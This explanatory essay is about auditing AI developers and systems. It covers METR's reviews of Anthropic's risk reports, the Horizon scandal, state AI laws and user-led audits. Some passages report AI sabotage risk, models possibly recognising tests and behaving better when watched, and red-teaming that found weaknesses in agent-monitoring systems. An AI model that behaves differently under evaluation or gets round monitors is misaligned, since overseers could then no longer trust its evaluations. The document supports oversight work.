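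Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its models had improved over the previous three months. But US law also makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, so its lawyers had a strong incentive to mention a threshold the company might soon cross.

### When courts took the supplier's word

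Over-reliance on a supplier's engineers long predates today's AI. From 1999 the Post Office, a British state-owned company, required the sub-postmasters who ran its branches to use Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the branch's sub-postmaster responsible. More than 900 people were convicted over the following years, mostly in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

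A sub-postmaster could see the shortfall on the screen but not the records that might explain it. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu held the best evidence, so the courts depended on its engineers to tell them whether its software was reliable.

In 2007 the Post Office won a civil case against Lee Castleton, who had disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 at his branch in Bridlington. The judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu support engineer, had testified about the system. She later complained in an internal note, since published by a public inquiry, that Fujitsu had not disclosed all the relevant evidence. She had known that certain event logs existed but not whether Castleton's side had received them.

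In 2010 Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution at the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey. Shortly before the trial he had written a note about a bug that caused errors in some branch accounts. Misra's lawyers didn't learn about the bug, which was in a newer version of Horizon than the one involved in her case. The court sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Three years later Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and had breached his duty as an expert witness. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that he hadn't understood what that duty required.

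The High Court finally examined the software in detail in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), with independent experts on both sides and access to Fujitsu's fault records. It found that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust", that bugs could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

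Horizon was conventional software, and its engineers could in principle trace any fault to a line of code. An engineer who vouches for a large AI model can't trace faults that way. The errors were similar, though. Fujitsu's staff had a commercial relationship to protect, and they knew about logs and bugs that nobody else in the courtroom would have known to ask for. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, METR could ask detailed questions, and the miscount was discovered because the company was willing to answer them.

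### Asking better questions and publishing the answers

Most of the problems with Anthropic's survey would have been easy to avoid. METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. A company could also ask half the staff what the model can do and the other half what it can't. If the two halves answer very differently, the wording is influencing the result.

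A company that needs to clarify some answers should contact everyone who answered, or a random selection, and have someone outside the team talk to them. Otherwise it will again correct errors in only one direction.

The counts should appear next to the summary. Anthropic could have written:

> We asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven chose "unlikely (under 50%)", the lowest answer we offered. We contacted the other five. Four then told us it was unlikely, and one never answered the question directly.

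This is longer than "none of the participants", but a reader can see the weaknesses without knowing anything about AI. It also protects the writer, because she has to look up the fifth answer before finishing the paragraph.

Someone with full access should also have the job of disagreeing in public. Anthropic commissioned an internal review of the February report and shared it with METR, but readers of the report couldn't see the review. In a section of the August report, Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might act against the company's wishes. That may catch errors, but Anthropic trained Claude, which is also one of the models under review.

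A named person who can publish an objection without the company's approval would be more convincing, especially if she really holds the view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that groups thought more productively when a member truly disagreed than when someone played the part. The five staff who first gave a different answer would have been good choices. Publication is essential, since Chambers's complaint did not help Castleton while it stayed inside Fujitsu. But naming a junior employee could damage her career, so the company may have to choose someone senior or from outside.

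Even a neutral survey shows only what staff believe. METR suggested that Anthropic also track measures such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on each part of its research. These are imperfect proxies, but they don't depend on how staff feel, and they might give an earlier warning. A company can also check its staff's judgment by asking them to predict how long a set of tasks will take with a new model, then timing the work.

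The same approach works for the tools engineers use to interpret a model. Before a team explains a welfare model to a regulator, a colleague could plant a fault in a copy of its data, as Kaur and colleagues did with the false ages, and see whether the team notices. If the team explains the fault away, the regulator has good reason to doubt the team's account of the real model.

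## Independent experts who interpret the evidence for the public

A regulator who doubts an engineer's account of her own system can ask an outside expert to examine the evidence. The public rarely sees all of that evidence, so it has to judge the report partly by the terms the expert worked under. The engineer's company usually negotiates these terms before the work begins, and it can use them to limit what the public learns without changing the expert's conclusions.

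### The terms of a review

Someone has to pay the reviewer, and in financial auditing the audited company does. An accounting firm that approves false accounts can lose its business, as Arthur Andersen did after its client Enron collapsed. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents this as a model for AI. But the threat to Andersen's reputation didn't protect Enron's investors, and few bad AI audits will lead to a failure as obvious as a bankruptcy.

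METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, and it would have little to report without the access they give it.

The company decides how much the reviewer can see, from its finished report alone to the underlying data and the model itself. The reviewer also needs to be able to question people. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying, "These auditors need access to people, primarily." He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

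The company may also want the right to redact parts of the report or veto its publication. A veto can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. Suppose outsiders review four models and find one dangerous. If the company vetoes that review, the public sees only the three favourable reviews.

The last choice is how much the reviewer publishes, and whether she may tell readers that something is missing. Letting her say so does the company little harm, and if she can't, readers can't tell a weak case from a strong one with the evidence removed.

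### How METR's terms changed

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own, such as planting flaws in safety research. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal critique by Anthropic staff, written answers, and interviews with key employees. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its verdict would depend on, and published the checklist but couldn't publish the answers.

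Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four tests, which would suit almost any report:

1. Scope: what kind of material is missing, and how much?
2. Justification: are the stated reasons good ones?
3. Balance: has the company weighed its own interests reasonably against the public's interest in knowing?
4. Materiality: does the missing material bear on any disagreement about the conclusions?

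METR found the redactions small and fair. They mostly covered technical details of training that could have helped competitors. The only material ones concerned how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing, and added some details about the differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.

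Anthropic also corrected its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. The corrections improved the report, but readers could not tell how good the company's first attempt had been. METR avoided this problem with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026 by reviewing two drafts separately, and did the same for the report on automated research. It agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. One worry was that the model might recognise a test and behave better in it. Here too, the model's uneventful public use partly reassured METR.

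A report with no redactions can still withhold evidence, and this can be harder to notice than a redaction, which leaves a visible gap. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February 2026 report on automated research, but the report relied substantially on evidence it didn't include. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

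In 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide what METR disclosed of their non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Its six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave them company computers and a place to work, and has no veto over their risk analysis.

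Five days later METR published a review under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report on whether its models might act against people's wishes, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight".

| | Pilot, October 2025 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Research assessment, November 2026 |
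|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Full report, some internal documents, staff interviews | Internal report only | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Redact its own report and withhold the checklist answers | Redact or veto METR's review | Redact non-public information |
| What it did | Made small redactions, withheld the answers | Neither | Redacted most of the key evidence |

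Anthropic gave up its veto, yet it redacted far more in November than before. The two changes are probably connected. A reviewer who studies how the company trains its models learns many more trade secrets than one who reads only a finished report, and the company will not want those secrets published.

All this access is voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

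### The assessment of 5 November 2026

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over that period. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

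This was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa recounts that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main public evidence was Anthropic's composite score across many benchmarks, adapted from an index by the research group Epoch AI.

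| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.3 times the old pace, Anthropic makes nearly 16 months' worth of progress in a year, compared with three years' worth at three times the pace.

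The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of method, which matters at least as much because most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. METR suggested two explanations for the low figure in the third row. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, in which case the later speedup is smaller than it looks. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them less trustworthy.

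METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If the pace doubled, that would mean Anthropic would have worked about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

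Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. A safer sentence would be: "METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, but the true figure could be much lower or higher."

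### What readers can still check

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

METR did so in a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table is limited because METR could not always describe a redaction clearly without revealing what was redacted. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the company's methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The next table lists three of METR's conclusions and the support a reader gets for each.

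| Conclusion | What readers have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Benchmark scores and several analyses of them | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes most of the speedup | METR's guess of 80% and its reasons for doubt | Figures for each stage of training |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | The conclusion itself | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |

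A reader with some statistical skill can partly check the first conclusion by fitting a new trend to the scores and seeing how much it depends on particular models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at publicly available models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace. The scores of internal models make that argument hard to defend. Outsiders can't verify those scores yet, but they can test any of those models that Anthropic later releases.

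Readers have to take the other two conclusions largely on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the limits on METR's access. That seems right for the first conclusion, which public evidence supports. The third conclusion matters most for what happens next, but there is almost no public evidence for it.

METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might reach a different figure from the same material. METR's own team was not unanimous. A good remedy would be for Anthropic to show all the evidence to a second group, which would write down its estimate before hearing METR's. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would learn how much the estimate depends on who interprets it.

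Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the information was too commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

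Byrne's request addresses Anthropic's stated objection, because a committee can read a document without publishing it. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, and the MPs would need an expert to interpret the figures for them. But Anthropic already lets six outsiders use its internal systems, so it must trust some people to keep its secrets.

### Should evaluators work inside the company?

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore argues for embedding outside evaluators, who can see the material and give the public "reasoned conclusions". Anthropic wants these evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It requires them to be expert and independent, which means, among other things, that they hold no shares in the company.

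Short visits have produced findings that public tests could not. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI that year, which included someone from Redwood Research, also found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

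Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, but he doubts that they can share an office with them and stay impartial. He told Krywko that such auditors "really become part of the company", and that people who go to the same Friday drinks find it hard to criticise each other. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

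Their fear is reasonable. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work. The pool of experts is small, and they move between organizations. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should carry out its AI law, lists one writer who now works at Anthropic and an adviser who now works at OpenAI.

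So far METR doesn't look captured. At the end of its eleven weeks, it published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the company's own warning threshold. But familiarity takes longer than that to build, and METR itself noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. American law requires the lead partners on a company's financial audit to step aside after five years. AI evaluators could rotate sooner, and a colleague who never works at the company could review every report.

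Chiodo and Edwards also objected to redaction. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he reserved a right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thought a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

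The November assessment partly supports both sides. Anthropic allowed an awkward conclusion to be published, as Amodei had promised. But it classed most of the best evidence as "proprietary", and it made that decision alone. In the pilot, METR at least gave its opinion on whether the redactions were fair. In November, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa recounts. A neutral person, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could settle disputed redactions without publishing any secrets.

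An evaluator with a staff account might also see a model behave better than it usually does. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models respond differently to the same task depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI labs tended to be more cautious. Chiodo would sample a model's ordinary work, where nothing indicates that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't help people anticipate new problems. Evaluators could sample ordinary work and also test for new problems, running some of their tests from accounts that look like a customer's.

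Chiodo also wants the audit team to match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Two and a half people can't cover all those roles at a company the size of Anthropic. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture as well, which should broaden the expertise. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies, so readers of its findings will want to know how it keeps that business separate from its evaluation work.

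### What the Accord and the state laws make public

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the five dated commitments is to publish what the auditors find. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls.

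Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't yet make standard claims that anyone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues that evidence has to be public so that people can develop such standards. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

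The states have gone further than the White House, in different ways. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to publish those practices, which *Trust but Verify* describes as a way of producing evidence for future policy. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Reports of serious incidents go to a state office, which will publish only an anonymous yearly summary.

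New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

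| | Does an outsider have to check? | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, but with no deadline for finishing | A roadmap for safety controls |
| California SB 53 | No | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, a yearly summary of incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, audit results under the law's publication rules |

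Illinois's rules, as written, offer the public the most because they combine an outside check with requirements on what the auditor may see and what must be published. Their value in practice will depend largely on how much the published version contains. Transparency Coalition also describes a new California law, AB 1405, that creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered auditors from selling audits. A register can exclude frauds, but it doesn't give auditors better methods or more access.

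### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated hiring tools. Employers that use one must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit summary that employers publish centres on a single figure for each group, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

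Suppose a tool screens 1,200 applicants for a job:

| Group | Applied | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 200 | 72 | 36% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 128 | 32% | 0.89 |
| White men | 400 | 112 | 28% | 0.78 |
| Black women | 200 | 36 | 18% | 0.50 |

Black women pass at half the rate of Black men. The employer could not have seen this from separate figures for sex and race. Overall, 27.3% of women and 30.7% of men pass, a ratio of 0.89, and the ratio of Black to white applicants' pass rates is 0.90. The city sensibly also requires figures for each combination of sex and race.

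Anyone can check this arithmetic, but outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group. If the tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The ratio is 1.00, but if the top 20 are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

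Few applicants see a ratio. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with a poor ratio has an incentive to decide that its tool is not covered. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that vague definitions had left employers, vendors and auditors to decide what the law meant in practice.

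The State Comptroller's audit in December 2025 suggests that the city missed many violations. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. Even those who tried to complain might not have got through, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

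New York City therefore has a clear measure but poor enforcement. That looks easier to fix than the problem facing reviews of advanced AI, where capable investigators have no agreed measure. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement listing the hiring tools it uses and explaining why it thinks the law does or doesn't cover each one. Officials could then check a random sample without waiting for complaints.

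### Questions for any auditor's report

A reader needs no technical training to ask these questions, and a good report should answer most of them in its first few pages.

1. **What did the auditor check, and against what standard?** "We reviewed the company's safety" names no standard. "We checked whether the tool passes women at 80% or more of the rate for men" does.
2. **Who paid, and what else does the auditor need from the company?** Access, future contracts and job offers can matter as much as a fee.
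3. **What did the auditor ask for and not get?** This should include any check that the company stopped halfway.
4. **Who chose the people the auditor interviewed?** If managers chose them and sat in on the conversations, their answers deserve less weight.
5. **Could the company change or block the report?** If it could, the auditor should disclose whether it did, and whether she softened anything before publication.
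6. **Which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see?** A reader can accept the others and treat these as one expert's opinion.
7. **What result would have led to the opposite conclusion?** If the auditor can't name one, the company was never at risk of failing.
8. **Which version did the auditor examine, and when?** An audit of last year's hiring tool may not apply to this year's.
9. **Whose reports are missing?** A job applicant who finds 18 audits with good ratios should ask about the other 373 employers.
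10. **Has anyone else examined the same evidence?** If not, the reader is trusting one team's judgment, however honest that team may be.

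## Giving affected people the means to test a system themselves

Affected people can also test a system without waiting for an auditor. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping tended to cut Black people out of photos and keep white people in. Others uploaded their own pictures to see whether the same thing happened, and posted the results.

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Kingsley, 2023) compares this case with three others in which users investigated a system together without anyone organising them. Apple Card customers compared their credit limits and asked whether Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, gave women less credit. Users also investigated ImageNet Roulette, an art project that put labels on people's photos. In these two cases and the first, most users sent only one tweet, yet the operator or a public authority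 examined the algorithm. In the fourth case, some users thought an app that turned selfies into 19th-century portraits changed people's race. Most users never raised the issue, possibly because no journalist or celebrity had.

The tweets justified an investigation but didn't reliably predict its findings. Twitter's own tests, published in 2021, showed that its cropping departed from equal treatment by four percentage points in favour of white people over Black people, and by eight in favour of women over men. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants and found no unlawful discrimination.

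Kingsley also found that each case had several hundred separate conversations, so users could easily miss what others had discovered. Researchers have since built tools to help people without technical training collect better evidence and put it in one place.

### From an opinion to a report in half an hour

Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford University built IndieLabel to let ordinary users audit Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as *The New York Times* use those scores to send comments to a moderator or reject them. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how the tool works.

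Suppose a disabled woman suspects that Perspective API penalises the way she and her friends write about disability. She begins by rating about 20 comments on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with more near the borderline, where her opinion is most informative.

IndieLabel then takes about 30 seconds to train a small model of her judgment, which predicts how she would rate a much larger collection of comments. It can do this from 20 ratings because it also has ratings from many other people and looks for those whose opinions resemble hers, much as a film site does to recommend films. She can rate more comments to improve the model.

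Next she chooses a topic from a menu or makes her own by typing a few words, such as terms for disability. A chart shows where Perspective API's scores agree and disagree with her predicted ratings. She opens the disagreements, picks out the comments that show the problem, and writes a note on why each is or isn't toxic. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour and produces a report she can send to the developer.

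IndieLabel uses the user's opinion as the standard for judging a system's output, whereas most tests use the output as the standard and collect the user's opinion of it. IndieLabel's approach suits a question like toxicity, which has no factual answer to look up.

But most of that opinion is a prediction. Suppose she disagrees with Perspective API about the toxicity of 500 out of 10,000 comments, and her model correctly predicts her view 90% of the time. The chart will show 450 of the real disagreements, plus 950 comments on which she and Perspective API agree. About two-thirds of the apparent disagreements would be the model's mistakes. So she has to read each comment before putting it in the report, and she shouldn't quote the total from the chart.

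Lam's team tried IndieLabel with 17 people without technical backgrounds. Working independently, the participants found the same kinds of problems that experts found in earlier audits. They also found some that experts had overlooked. For example, Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments about race or sexual assault, and to slurs reclaimed by the people they once targeted. It also missed some veiled forms of hatred.

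The people testing the system didn't always agree. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement, and the developer has to choose a policy either way. Lam wants developers to make that choice deliberately, before release.

Lam thinks the method could also work for social media feeds and for tools that rate job applicants. Feeds seem more promising, because anyone can say whether a comment offends them or a post wastes their time. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the tool was wrong about her without knowing who else applied.

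### Reports that a developer can use

Users often complain to developers by sending a screenshot and an angry sentence. From these, the developer can't tell what the user typed, whether the problem recurs, or who it harms. Wesley Deng and colleagues designed WeAudit (2025) to address this lack of information, after asking users and the people who build AI products what they needed.

WeAudit lets users investigate AI image generators by comparing the results of two prompts side by side. Someone might enter "a good parent" and "a good parent in a wheelchair", and see whether children appear in only one set of pictures. Users can read and discuss what others have found, and complete a structured report explaining what they saw and why it could do harm. Comparing prompts makes it easier to notice what is missing from a picture, and the discussion lets others repeat the test or disagree.

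Deng and colleagues tested WeAudit in a three-week study with users, then interviewed industry practitioners who work on generative AI. WeAudit helped users notice and think through possible harms, and describe them in ways the practitioners thought they could act on. These results are encouraging, but interviews can't show whether a company would delay a release because of a user's report.

The best way to find out what a report lacks is probably to give it to someone who would have to act on it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) did this with real audit records and four people who evaluate AI for e-commerce businesses. They worked through the records with the questions they would have to answer at their own companies, and the researchers checked which ones the records answered. Any group that plans to collect hundreds of reports could do the same with its first five.

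Some people inside companies want these reports. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners who had involved users in audits. Three had done so on their own initiative to help press their organisations to fix unfair behaviour. A well-documented report may therefore help an employee persuade the company to fix a problem, even if the user never hears about the discussion.

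### Patients, parents and teachers as auditors

IndieLabel and WeAudit start with a system that already produces output. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, asked what people without AI expertise would need to audit a system at any stage, including before it is built. The University of Glasgow led the project.

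Its 17 participants, who were patient representatives, teachers and parents, considered two systems. SPARRA, which the Scottish health service uses, predicts who is likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The School Attachment Monitor, or SAM, is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. The participants had to identify each system's possible effects, decide how to measure them, and suggest tools that would help.

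They identified effects easily, including some that published lists of AI harms leave out. The University of Glasgow quotes Fringi as saying that they sometimes raised issues the developers didn't seem to have considered. Experts might also have found the effects missing from the lists if they had spent as long on the same two systems.

Participants also changed the design of the audit. The researchers had asked mainly about harms, but participants wanted to record benefits too, which is reasonable because the tool might get sick people treated sooner. They found "pass" and "fail" too restrictive and asked for a third option for effects that were neither. They also wanted to know who was running the audit and what the system was for.

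Measurement was much harder. Participants found it daunting and struggled when working alone, but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of measures others had used. Suppose a parent worries that SAM will misread children who stammer. A facilitator could ask what a mistake would look like, how someone would know it was a mistake, and which children to compare. The parent might then arrive at a usable measure that compares how often SAM disagrees with a psychologist about children who stammer with how often it disagrees about other children. The parent would supply everything specific to the problem, and the facilitator would only need to know what a measure consists of.

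The project has turned this kind of help into an interactive diagram, which O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson describe in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*. The auditor first specifies whether the system predicts something or generates content, then how much of the system they can see. Each path leads to a list of steps, with definitions that appear when the auditor points at a technical word. The team uses the word "events" instead of "harms" in the diagram because it considers "harm" too subjective. For each event, the auditor can assess how likely and how large it is, and whether it is good or bad. The diagram is an early design that the team still has to test in different fields. The project released a free auditing tool in February 2026 and is preparing training and support for certification, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project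 launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

### How members of the public weigh fairness

An audit of a public service also involves choices about whom to protect first. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) studied how 110 people made these choices. Each considered up to three of 13 government uses of AI, such as allocating public housing or detecting immigration fraud. They first watched a short video on AI bias and saw sample answers from an invented social worker.

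The participants mostly agreed on general principles. Nearly 74% rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data to be fair, and 87% thought it should sometimes take people's backgrounds into account. Their answers were less consistent when principles conflicted. Although 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, 49.5% agreed that it should focus only on its main goals and ignore them, so at least 39% agreed with both statements. A yes-or-no survey is therefore a poor way to consult the public on a trade-off. A better question would present a particular choice, such as whether to delay 20 more honest claimants to prevent five debts.

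They did rate some uses as riskier than others, putting the risk of a mistake at 4.3 out of 5 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.2 for managing renewable energy. Their ratings also rose with the severity the researchers had assigned to each use, but by only 0.14 points for each step on a five-point scale.

Participants were given a list of groups and asked which ones a system might harm. 81.5% of responses included at least one group that the researchers had expected, and participants picked about 52% of the expected groups on average. They usually noticed risks to racial minorities, but when the researchers thought parents were at risk, participants picked them only 29% of the time. Amsterdam's officials had also overlooked parents.

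Several people together should miss less than one person alone. If each has an independent 29% chance of thinking of parents, the chance that at least one person in a group of ten will think of them is about 97%. Ten people with similar lives will do worse, because they tend to overlook the same things.

This scoring counted it as a false positive when participants named a group that the researchers hadn't listed, such as veterans. But the main reason to ask non-experts is that they may notice things experts miss. It would be fairer to investigate those extra groups before deciding who was wrong.

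The researchers also report that the groups participants thought were at risk differed from those they wanted developers to put first. Veterans and parents came up more often as groups at risk than as priorities, while poorer people came up more often as priorities. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and naming one priority is a different task from ticking every group at risk. The participants were paid online workers who may have had no personal stake in the systems, and Eric's answers may have nudged them towards social justice.

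### What twelve bad answers can prove

Striking examples are easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose the city's benefits chatbot answers 60,000 questions a year about refused claims, and a charity has collected 12 answers that failed to mention the right to appeal. The number of failures depends on how many of them reach the charity:

failure rate = failures reported / (answers given × share of failures reported)

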